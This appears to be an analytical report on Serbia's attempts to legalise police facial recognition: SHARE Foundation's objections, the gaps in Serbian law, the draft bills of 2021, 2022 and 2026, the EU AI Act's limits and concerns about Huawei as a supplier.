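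These drafts dealt directly with the software for processing biometric data, which the ministry had barely described in 2019. The ministry also adopted many of SHARE's June proposals on technical and organisational safeguards. Its November version provided for biometric surveillance only in very restricted situations. SHARE still opposed any such surveillance in public spaces and argued in its *Komentari na Nacrt Procene uticaja radnji obrade podataka o ličnosti* (2022) that the ministry had left the main problems unsolved.

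SHARE first wanted the ministry to show that facial recognition was necessary by naming each problem it hoped to solve, explaining how the technology would solve it and how success would be measured, and saying why existing or less intrusive methods were not enough.

SHARE also objected to the way the ministry scored risks. The usual method is to rate how serious a harm would be and how likely it is, each from 1 to 5, and to multiply the two:

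risk = severity × likelihood

There are 25 possible combinations of severity and likelihood. The ministry classed ten as negligible and four as significant or unacceptable, while SHARE proposed five negligible and eight significant or unacceptable. SHARE argued that a grave harm should never count as negligible just because it is unlikely. But its own scale was not much stricter in such cases. It classed the gravest harm at the lowest likelihood, which scores 5 × 1 = 5, as tolerable, requiring only monitoring.

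The ministry rated two risks, profiling and the indiscriminate use of facial recognition, as unacceptable, then lowered both to "significant" because of its safeguards. SHARE replied that no safeguard can reduce an unacceptable risk. That is too strong as a general rule, because an impact assessment is meant to determine whether safeguards can reduce a high risk. SHARE's argument about the safeguards themselves was stronger. The safeguards included background checks on recruits and continuous training for officers, and the ministry did not show how much either would reduce the risk of indiscriminate use.

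SHARE also demanded a court order for each use of facial recognition. It compared the technology with covert surveillance and computer searches of data, for which Serbia's Criminal Procedure Code already requires a court order. The comparison works well for tracing a known suspect through stored footage but is harder to apply to a live search, in which the software scans everyone who passes. For a live search, a judge would have to approve the list of people sought, the place and the period instead of the surveillance of one person.

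The last two objections were more practical. The ministry would let officers copy data onto memory cards, discs, USB sticks and external drives, and could then no longer control who saw the data. SHARE recalled leaked footage of a car crash outside the government building, and said the public had never learned whether anyone was punished. The ministry also wrote that police could compare faces with "existing" records, without saying which ones. SHARE argued that the data protection law requires the ministry to specify the records.

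SHARE said the Commissioner had to approve an assessment before the matter could go any further. But the law only requires the police to ask for his opinion, not to get a favourable one. A negative opinion would therefore stop the project only if he also issued a ban or the ministry chose to comply.

### Does existing law already allow facial recognition?

In 2019 the ministry claimed it already had a legal basis in the Law on Police and the 2018 law on police records. Its best argument relies on Article 13 of the records law (not Article 13 of the data protection law), which allows the ministry to collect and process recordings using ordinary cameras and equipment for "recognition and identification". The permitted purposes include monitoring public gatherings and using biometric data to identify and find offenders and missing people. Article 47 includes biometric data among the contents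 of the ministry's video records. Parliament evidently expected the police to use biometrics in some form.

The three organisations replied that the laws are inconsistent with each other. The records law defines video surveillance as watching and recording a space and transmitting the signal, and does not mention recognition. The Law on Police, which governs filming in public places, refers only to equipment for recording and photography and, separately, to devices that read number plates. Neither law explains what recognition equipment is, whose biometric data it may use or how the police should obtain that data. The Serbian word *lice* means both "face" and "person", so the phrase usually read as "facial biometric data" could equally mean biometric data about a person, which would include fingerprints.

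The two laws also give different storage periods. Under the Law on Police, officers must destroy recordings within a year if they cannot use them in proceedings. Under the records law, officers must keep recordings for at least 30 days, and for up to five years if they find people or events in the footage that require action. The period that applied would determine how far back police could search.

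A weaker argument from the organisations was that the police may identify people only from ordinary recordings, because Article 13 of the records law mentions collecting only video and audio. Facial recognition also starts from an ordinary recording. Under the data protection law, biometric data results from "specific technical processing" that allows someone to be uniquely identified, so footage of a face becomes biometric data when software turns it into a template. The records law does not clearly authorise that step, as it would have to.

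Pisarić, who teaches law at the University of Novi Sad, reached a similar conclusion in 2026. She found that Article 47 of the records law does not meet the requirements of Articles 5 and 13 of the data protection law because it does not specify which types of biometric data the police may store. She makes this point briefly in a footnote, but it follows from the wording of the two laws. The records law mentions biometric identification, but Article 13 requires more than a mention. The data protection law also requires other laws to conform to it and gave the state until the end of 2020 to amend the older ones, which Pisarić says it still has not done for the police.

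Commissioner Milan Marinović agrees that the legal basis is missing. He told RFE/RL in 2022 that facial recognition would remain illegal in Serbia until a proper framework was in place. Unlike SHARE, which opposes the technology itself, he objects only to using it without adequate rules.

Marinović considers the most important rule to be that the police database of criminals and missing people is kept separate from the state's database of ordinary citizens, which is built from their identity cards and passports. He wants the citizens' database closely guarded and access to it limited. He said that the ministry had not yet met these requirements and that he would not sign off on any law until it did. Article 55 obliges ministries to seek his opinion on such bills but gives him no veto.

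Separating the databases would prevent the police from routinely identifying anyone in a crowd, which is what protesters fear most. But the police also could not use the software to identify a burglar with no criminal record unless the law gave them limited access to the ID photos. A new law would have to specify who could grant that access and for which crimes.

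## The attempts to legalise facial recognition and the EU's concerns

The interior ministry published bills in 2021 and 2022 that would have given police the legal basis they lack for facial recognition, but the government withdrew them both times. The ministry tried again in 2026 with bills that no longer contain the most disputed provisions.

### The 2021 draft and the talks that followed

The ministry published its first draft Law on Internal Affairs in August 2021. It would have let police across the country capture people's faces in public spaces and analyse them automatically in real time. During the three-week public debate, the SHARE Foundation asked for a moratorium, objecting that the ministry had not shown why it needed to watch the whole population or assessed the effect on vulnerable groups, journalists and activists. EDRi wrote to the government that the provisions were incompatible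 with the European Convention on Human Rights, which Serbia ratified in 2004. Gwendoline Delbos-Corfield, a French Green member of the European Parliament, called on the government to drop the articles on biometric surveillance. The government withdrew the whole bill in September.

The ministry held its first consultation on 30 September, which it said was a response to the criticism. According to the SHARE Foundation, later meetings covered how the camera system worked, data protection, the impact assessment and, in July 2022, other disputed parts of the bill.

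The ministry published its new bills in December 2022, when the revised impact assessment was still a working draft, even though an assessment is supposed to establish what is acceptable before a law permits it.

### The December 2022 drafts

The second attempt consisted of a new draft Law on Internal Affairs and a separate draft on data processing and police records. According to the SHARE Foundation's *What are the provisions of new policing draft laws*, software would have detected faces while the cameras were recording and extracted biometric data from the captured pictures. The police would have kept pictures with biometric facial features for 72 hours. If 100,000 people passed the cameras each day, as in the earlier example, the police would have held about 300,000 such pictures at any time, nearly all of people not suspected of anything.

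Officers could use the software to find someone who had committed or prepared an offence that the state prosecutes on its own initiative, or to find a missing victim of such an offence. This category is defined by how an offence is prosecuted, not how serious it is, and it includes ordinary theft, which carries up to three years in prison in Serbia.

The drafts provided for two kinds of search. An "automated" search was live and limited either to certain locations or to people the police had selected through security profiles. A "semi-automated" search was retrospective. Officers could run a face from the system through the ministry's other databases to identify the person, or trace the movements of someone they had already identified.

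The bills named both kinds of facial recognition search, but only the working draft of the impact assessment explained the difference. The ministry can rewrite an assessment without asking parliament, so it could easily have loosened the limits on live search.

SHARE's main legal objection was that police would collect everyone's biometric data under their ordinary powers, without a court order. To identify a suspect, they would also have to follow the Criminal Procedure Code, which sets different conditions for different covert measures. The bills did not make clear which conditions applied, so a judge might have had a role in some searches, but not in collecting the data they relied on.

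The government withdrew the bill on 26 December, during a public debate it had extended at civic groups' request, and promised "broad consultations" on the next version. The SHARE Foundation called the withdrawal a victory in *Round two of the battle against mass biometric surveillance* and repeated its argument that indiscriminate biometric surveillance of public spaces violates Serbia's constitution. No court has ruled on that argument in relation to these bills, because parliament never passed them.

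### The 2026 drafts

Between January and April 2023, the ministry held talks with a working group of the National Convention on the European Union, a network of Serbian civil society organisations that follows the country's membership negotiations. But the ministry wrote the third version of the draft law on its own. In November 2024 it set up a working group made up only of its own representatives, with a deadline of the end of January 2025, according to the Convention's *Joint Comments on the Draft Law on Internal Affairs* (2026). In August 2025 it invited the Convention to consultations, but the Convention declined, saying it was pointless to discuss a new law while the police were violating the existing one every day.

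The draft finally appeared in April 2026, with almost 300 articles. The public debate lasted from 3 to 24 April, or 14 working days, not counting Orthodox Easter. The ministry held debates on a data-processing bill and a weapons bill at the same time.

Article 57 of the draft covers cameras in public places. The Belgrade Centre for Security Policy's *Komentar BCBP na Nacrt zakona o unutrasnjim poslovima 2026* (2026) reproduces it with proposed changes. Police could use audio and video surveillance to monitor, record and photograph people, objects and events, to recognise number plates and to detect minor offences. The listed uses do not include recognising faces. Police would have to put up notices or, failing that, announce publicly that they intended to use the system.

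The article would also let police use the surveillance systems of public authorities, organisations and companies, which would extend their reach far beyond the cameras they own. They would keep recordings for at least 30 days. The Centre wanted to change this to at most 30 days, because data protection law limits how long an authority may hold data and a minimum sets no upper limit. The minister would decide how police use the system.

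Article 57 leaves further use of the recordings to the data-processing bill. In its comments of 20 April, the Belgrade Centre for Security Policy praised the ministry for removing the most disputed provisions on biometric surveillance from that bill, and for separating the purposes of processing and the categories of people. But it criticised the bill for setting minimum storage periods, listing security measures without describing them, and using an undefined term, "passivisation" of data. The ministry had declared that the bill did not implement any EU rules, although the EU has both a general data protection regulation and a directive on police data.

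The Centre is credible on this point because it coordinated the 2023 talks and is otherwise critical of the drafts. But removing a permission falls short of the ban SHARE has asked for. If the new bill replaces the 2018 law on police records, the ministry could lose its best existing argument for facial recognition, the passage on equipment for "recognition and identification". The ministry could still propose the missing provisions later as a short amendment, which would attract less attention than a law of 300 articles.

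There is no sign that parliament has adopted either bill, though the evidence is incomplete. On 12 May the ministry published a report on the public debate, without a revised text. On 10 July parliament passed a weapons law. B92's *Završeno Osmo vanredno zasedanje Skupštine Srbije; Usvojeno svih 18 tačaka* (2026) lists that law, but not the internal affairs law, among the main results of an 18-item session. On 24 August the parliamentary committee for internal affairs was considering amendments on the DNA register and an agreement on Interpol's privileges, according to the National Assembly of Serbia's *30th Sitting of the Defence and Internal Affairs Committee* (2026).

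On 30 July, the justice ministry published a draft data protection law to replace the one from 2018. The draft has 175 articles instead of 102. *Serbia's draft Personal Data Protection Law*, by the lawyer Petar Mijatovic, lists biometric identification among the draft's new subjects. The draft puts data processing by police and security bodies in a separate part, and the general rules would apply wherever that part has a gap. Anyone using a high-risk AI system would have to carry out an impact assessment and get the Commissioner's opinion. New rules on video surveillance would cover public areas and limit the storage of footage to six months.

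It is unclear whether the cap would apply to the police, since it belongs to the general rules and the police bill sets its own periods. Requiring an opinion on high-risk AI would change little for facial recognition, because the police already have to ask for one. The public consultation ran until 10 September. Parliamentary elections followed in late October, and by November the government that had written all these bills was out of office. Its successors will have to decide whether to pursue them.

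### Can safeguards make such a system acceptable?

Commissioner Marinović would accept facial recognition under a proper law with separate databases. SHARE is "absolutely opposed to any use of biometric surveillance in public spaces". It has proposed minimum safeguards in case the state goes ahead, such as a court order for each use, but these are not conditions for its consent.

Part of this disagreement is about principle. In a live search, a court order can limit whom the police look for, but not whom they scan. No safeguard will satisfy people who think the scan itself violates rights, though quite a few would satisfy those who think the harm begins when an officer learns a name. The scan would be less intrusive if facial templates that matched nobody were deleted within a second. The 72-hour storage in the 2022 drafts made it more intrusive, and so made SHARE's position easier to defend.

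The rest of the disagreement is about whether the safeguards would work in Serbia, where the ministry and police have reportedly failed to follow official orders. In October 2018 the Commissioner ordered the ministry to release its internal staffing rules to a police union. The Administrative Court upheld his order in July 2021, but the ministry never complied, according to the Belgrade Centre for Security Policy. The National Convention on the European Union reports that police have also failed to act on prosecutors' orders. Under the 2026 draft, the head of the ministry's internal control unit, which investigates police misconduct, would answer to the minister. The unit would therefore be unlikely to pursue an officer who misused the cameras on behalf of the minister's party.

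Some checks did work. Judges threw out several of the fines from the 2021 protests, and the ministry treated the Commissioner's opinion as a reason not to use facial recognition, at least in public. But these checks worked only after the event, and only because people knew that something had happened to them. If an officer traces a protester's movements through stored footage, the protester is not notified and has nothing to appeal.

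The safeguards also protect against different things. Separate databases would stop police from identifying strangers in a crowd, but would not protect an activist they already know. To trace that person through the city, they need only one good photograph from social media. Requiring a court order for each trace would protect the activist if judges are independent and the system records every search in a log that police cannot alter. Limiting the system to narrow purposes is the easiest safeguard to write into law, but police can also get around it most easily, since they can open an investigation into almost any protest.

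In a country with working courts and oversight, it seems defensible to search recorded footage for a suspect in a serious crime if a judge approves the search and it is run against a limited database. A permanent live search is much harder to defend. Based on the record up to 2026, SHARE had good reason to doubt that the ministry would keep to limited retrospective searches and not drift towards permanent live ones. A new government may behave better, but the governments after it will also inherit the cameras and the law.

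### The limits in the EU's AI Act

The EU itself chose safeguards over a complete ban. In 2023 the European Parliament wanted to ban all live facial recognition in public spaces, but the member states insisted on exceptions for the police. Article 5 of the AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans police from using live biometric identification in public except for three purposes: searching for missing people and victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation; preventing a specific and imminent threat to life or a real threat of a terrorist attack; and finding suspects in serious crimes listed in the Act.

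Police can use the exceptions only in member states that have passed a law allowing it. A state may set stricter rules or allow no live searches at all. Police may search only for particular people and must first assess the effect on fundamental rights. The 2022 Serbian drafts, as SHARE described them, would have allowed considerably more.

| | Serbia's December 2022 drafts | Live search under the AI Act |
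|---|---|---|
| Suspects | Any offence that the state prosecutes on its own initiative | Listed crimes with a maximum sentence of at least four years |
| Missing people | Missing victims of such offences | Missing persons, and victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation |
| Approval | No court order for collecting faces; unclear for searches | A judge or independent authority, in advance; in urgent cases police must apply within 24 hours |

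The Act is more lenient on retrospective searches, classing the software as high-risk but not prohibiting it. Police looking for a suspect or a convicted person need approval, within 48 hours at the latest, from a judge or an authority whose decisions courts can review. They do not need approval for the first identification of a possible suspect based on facts directly linked to the crime. Every search must have some link to a crime, a threat or a missing person.

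Serbia could therefore legalise both live and retrospective search and still meet the Act's requirements for membership. SHARE's demand goes further than EU law.

### What binds a candidate country

The AI Act does not bind the Serbian police. Serbia has been a candidate since 2012 and must bring its laws into line with the EU's by the time it joins. Until then, the EU uses the Act as a standard to judge it. With only two of 35 negotiating chapters provisionally closed, joining could take many years.

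Serbia has already agreed to harmonise its data protection law with European rules under its association agreement with the EU, in force since September 2013. It is also bound by the European Convention on Human Rights, which is separate from the EU. In *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights found that Moscow police had violated the rights of a peaceful lone protester by using facial recognition to identify him and then to arrest him in the metro. The court required detailed rules and strong safeguards against abuse, but did not rule out the technology. A Serbian protester in the same position could rely on that judgment.

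The EU's most immediate influence is money, which has given Serbia an incentive to pass a law whose two previous versions had included mass biometric surveillance. Under the Reform Agenda that the EU approved in October 2024, Serbia promised to adopt a new Law on Internal Affairs by June 2025, with a one-year grace period, in return for access to funds. The aims were to make the police more independent of the minister and to prevent torture, not to regulate cameras. The National Convention thought the ministry was rushing the bill through to avoid losing the money.

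### What the EU institutions have said

The European Commission published its latest annual report on Serbia's candidacy on 4 November 2026, as part of its enlargement package (*2026 Enlargement Package shows that reform commitment delivers progress towards EU membership*, 2026). According to *Kako je Evropska komisija ocenila Srbiju?* (2026), the report found that Serbia had moved backwards in four areas, the most in any year since it became a candidate. One was public administration, because in early 2026 the government had abolished the compulsory assessment of the effects of new regulations. A ministry proposing new surveillance powers would now have one less analysis to produce, although the abolished assessment is different from a data protection impact assessment.

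The Commission also saw no progress on Chapter 23, which covers the courts and fundamental rights. RFE/RL's summary of the main problems, in Tuhina's *Godišnji izveštaj o napretku Srbije donosi loše ocene iz Brisela za bivšu vlast*, lists state capture, media freedom, the rule of law, foreign policy and the glorification of war crimes, but not cameras.

The European Parliament has been much more direct. In its resolution of 8 July 2026, *2025 Commission report on Serbia*, members wrote that Serbia was getting discounted equipment and programs from China so that it could watch its citizens more closely. They named Huawei, the Safe City project in Belgrade and "advanced facial recognition in public spaces". They also condemned illegal surveillance of protesters and the misuse of personal data from public registries to retaliate against them. The misuse of registry data is directly relevant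 to Marinović's wish to keep the citizens' database closely guarded.

Parliament's resolutions are not binding, and this one is better evidence of political concern than of what the cameras do. It presents the deployment of facial recognition as fact, which goes beyond the public evidence, and gives no prices to support the claim of a discount. The members also criticised the Commission's "appeasing approach" to Serbia and urged it to use clearer language.

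### Huawei as a supplier

Concern about rights would remain even if Serbia replaced every Huawei camera with a European one. The software police tried to buy in 2021 was Swedish, and one of the programs BIRN's source described is Japanese. A separate concern about using a Chinese supplier is that Beijing could gain access to the footage or make Serbia dependent on Chinese equipment. That concern would apply even to cameras that only read number plates.

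The European Parliament's resolution mentioned Huawei among violations of fundamental rights, but separately discussed "the growing presence of Chinese security and surveillance technology" alongside missile purchases and joint exercises. Parliament also warned that Chinese companies were repeatedly receiving government contracts without enough transparency, a description that fits the secrecy over Belgrade's cameras, and called for EU procurement standards.

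The usual legal argument against Huawei is that China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations to assist the state's intelligence work. In June 2023 the European Commission said that Huawei and another Chinese company, ZTE, posed materially higher risks than other suppliers of 5G networks, and that member states were justified in restricting or excluding them. The Commission was assessing mobile networks inside the EU and did not consider police cameras in Serbia.

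The closest case involving Safe City equipment is from Lahore, Pakistan. The city's camera authority told the BBC in 2019 that its staff had found wi-fi cards in Huawei's camera cabinets and the company had removed them in 2017. Huawei called the matter a misunderstanding and said the cards were for diagnostics. The BBC did not show that anyone had used the cards to take footage.

Huawei denies that it would give Beijing access to its customers' data. Its founder, Ren Zhengfei, said in 2019 that the company had never received such a request and would refuse one. Critics reply that a Chinese company could not refuse such a request or admit to having received one, and outsiders cannot test either side's claim.

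No public evidence shows that footage from Belgrade has reached China. In 2019 the interior ministry said the system's network was isolated from the internet. That would make a secret transfer difficult, though engineers who service the equipment or install updates might still have access. An independent security audit could examine this without revealing where the cameras are or how police use them.

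The European Parliament is concerned about Russian as well as Chinese suppliers. It cited reports that Serbia had used EU pre-accession funds to buy biometric and forensic software for its police from Papilon, a Russian company under EU sanctions, and asked the Commission to ensure that EU-funded programmes comply with the sanctions.
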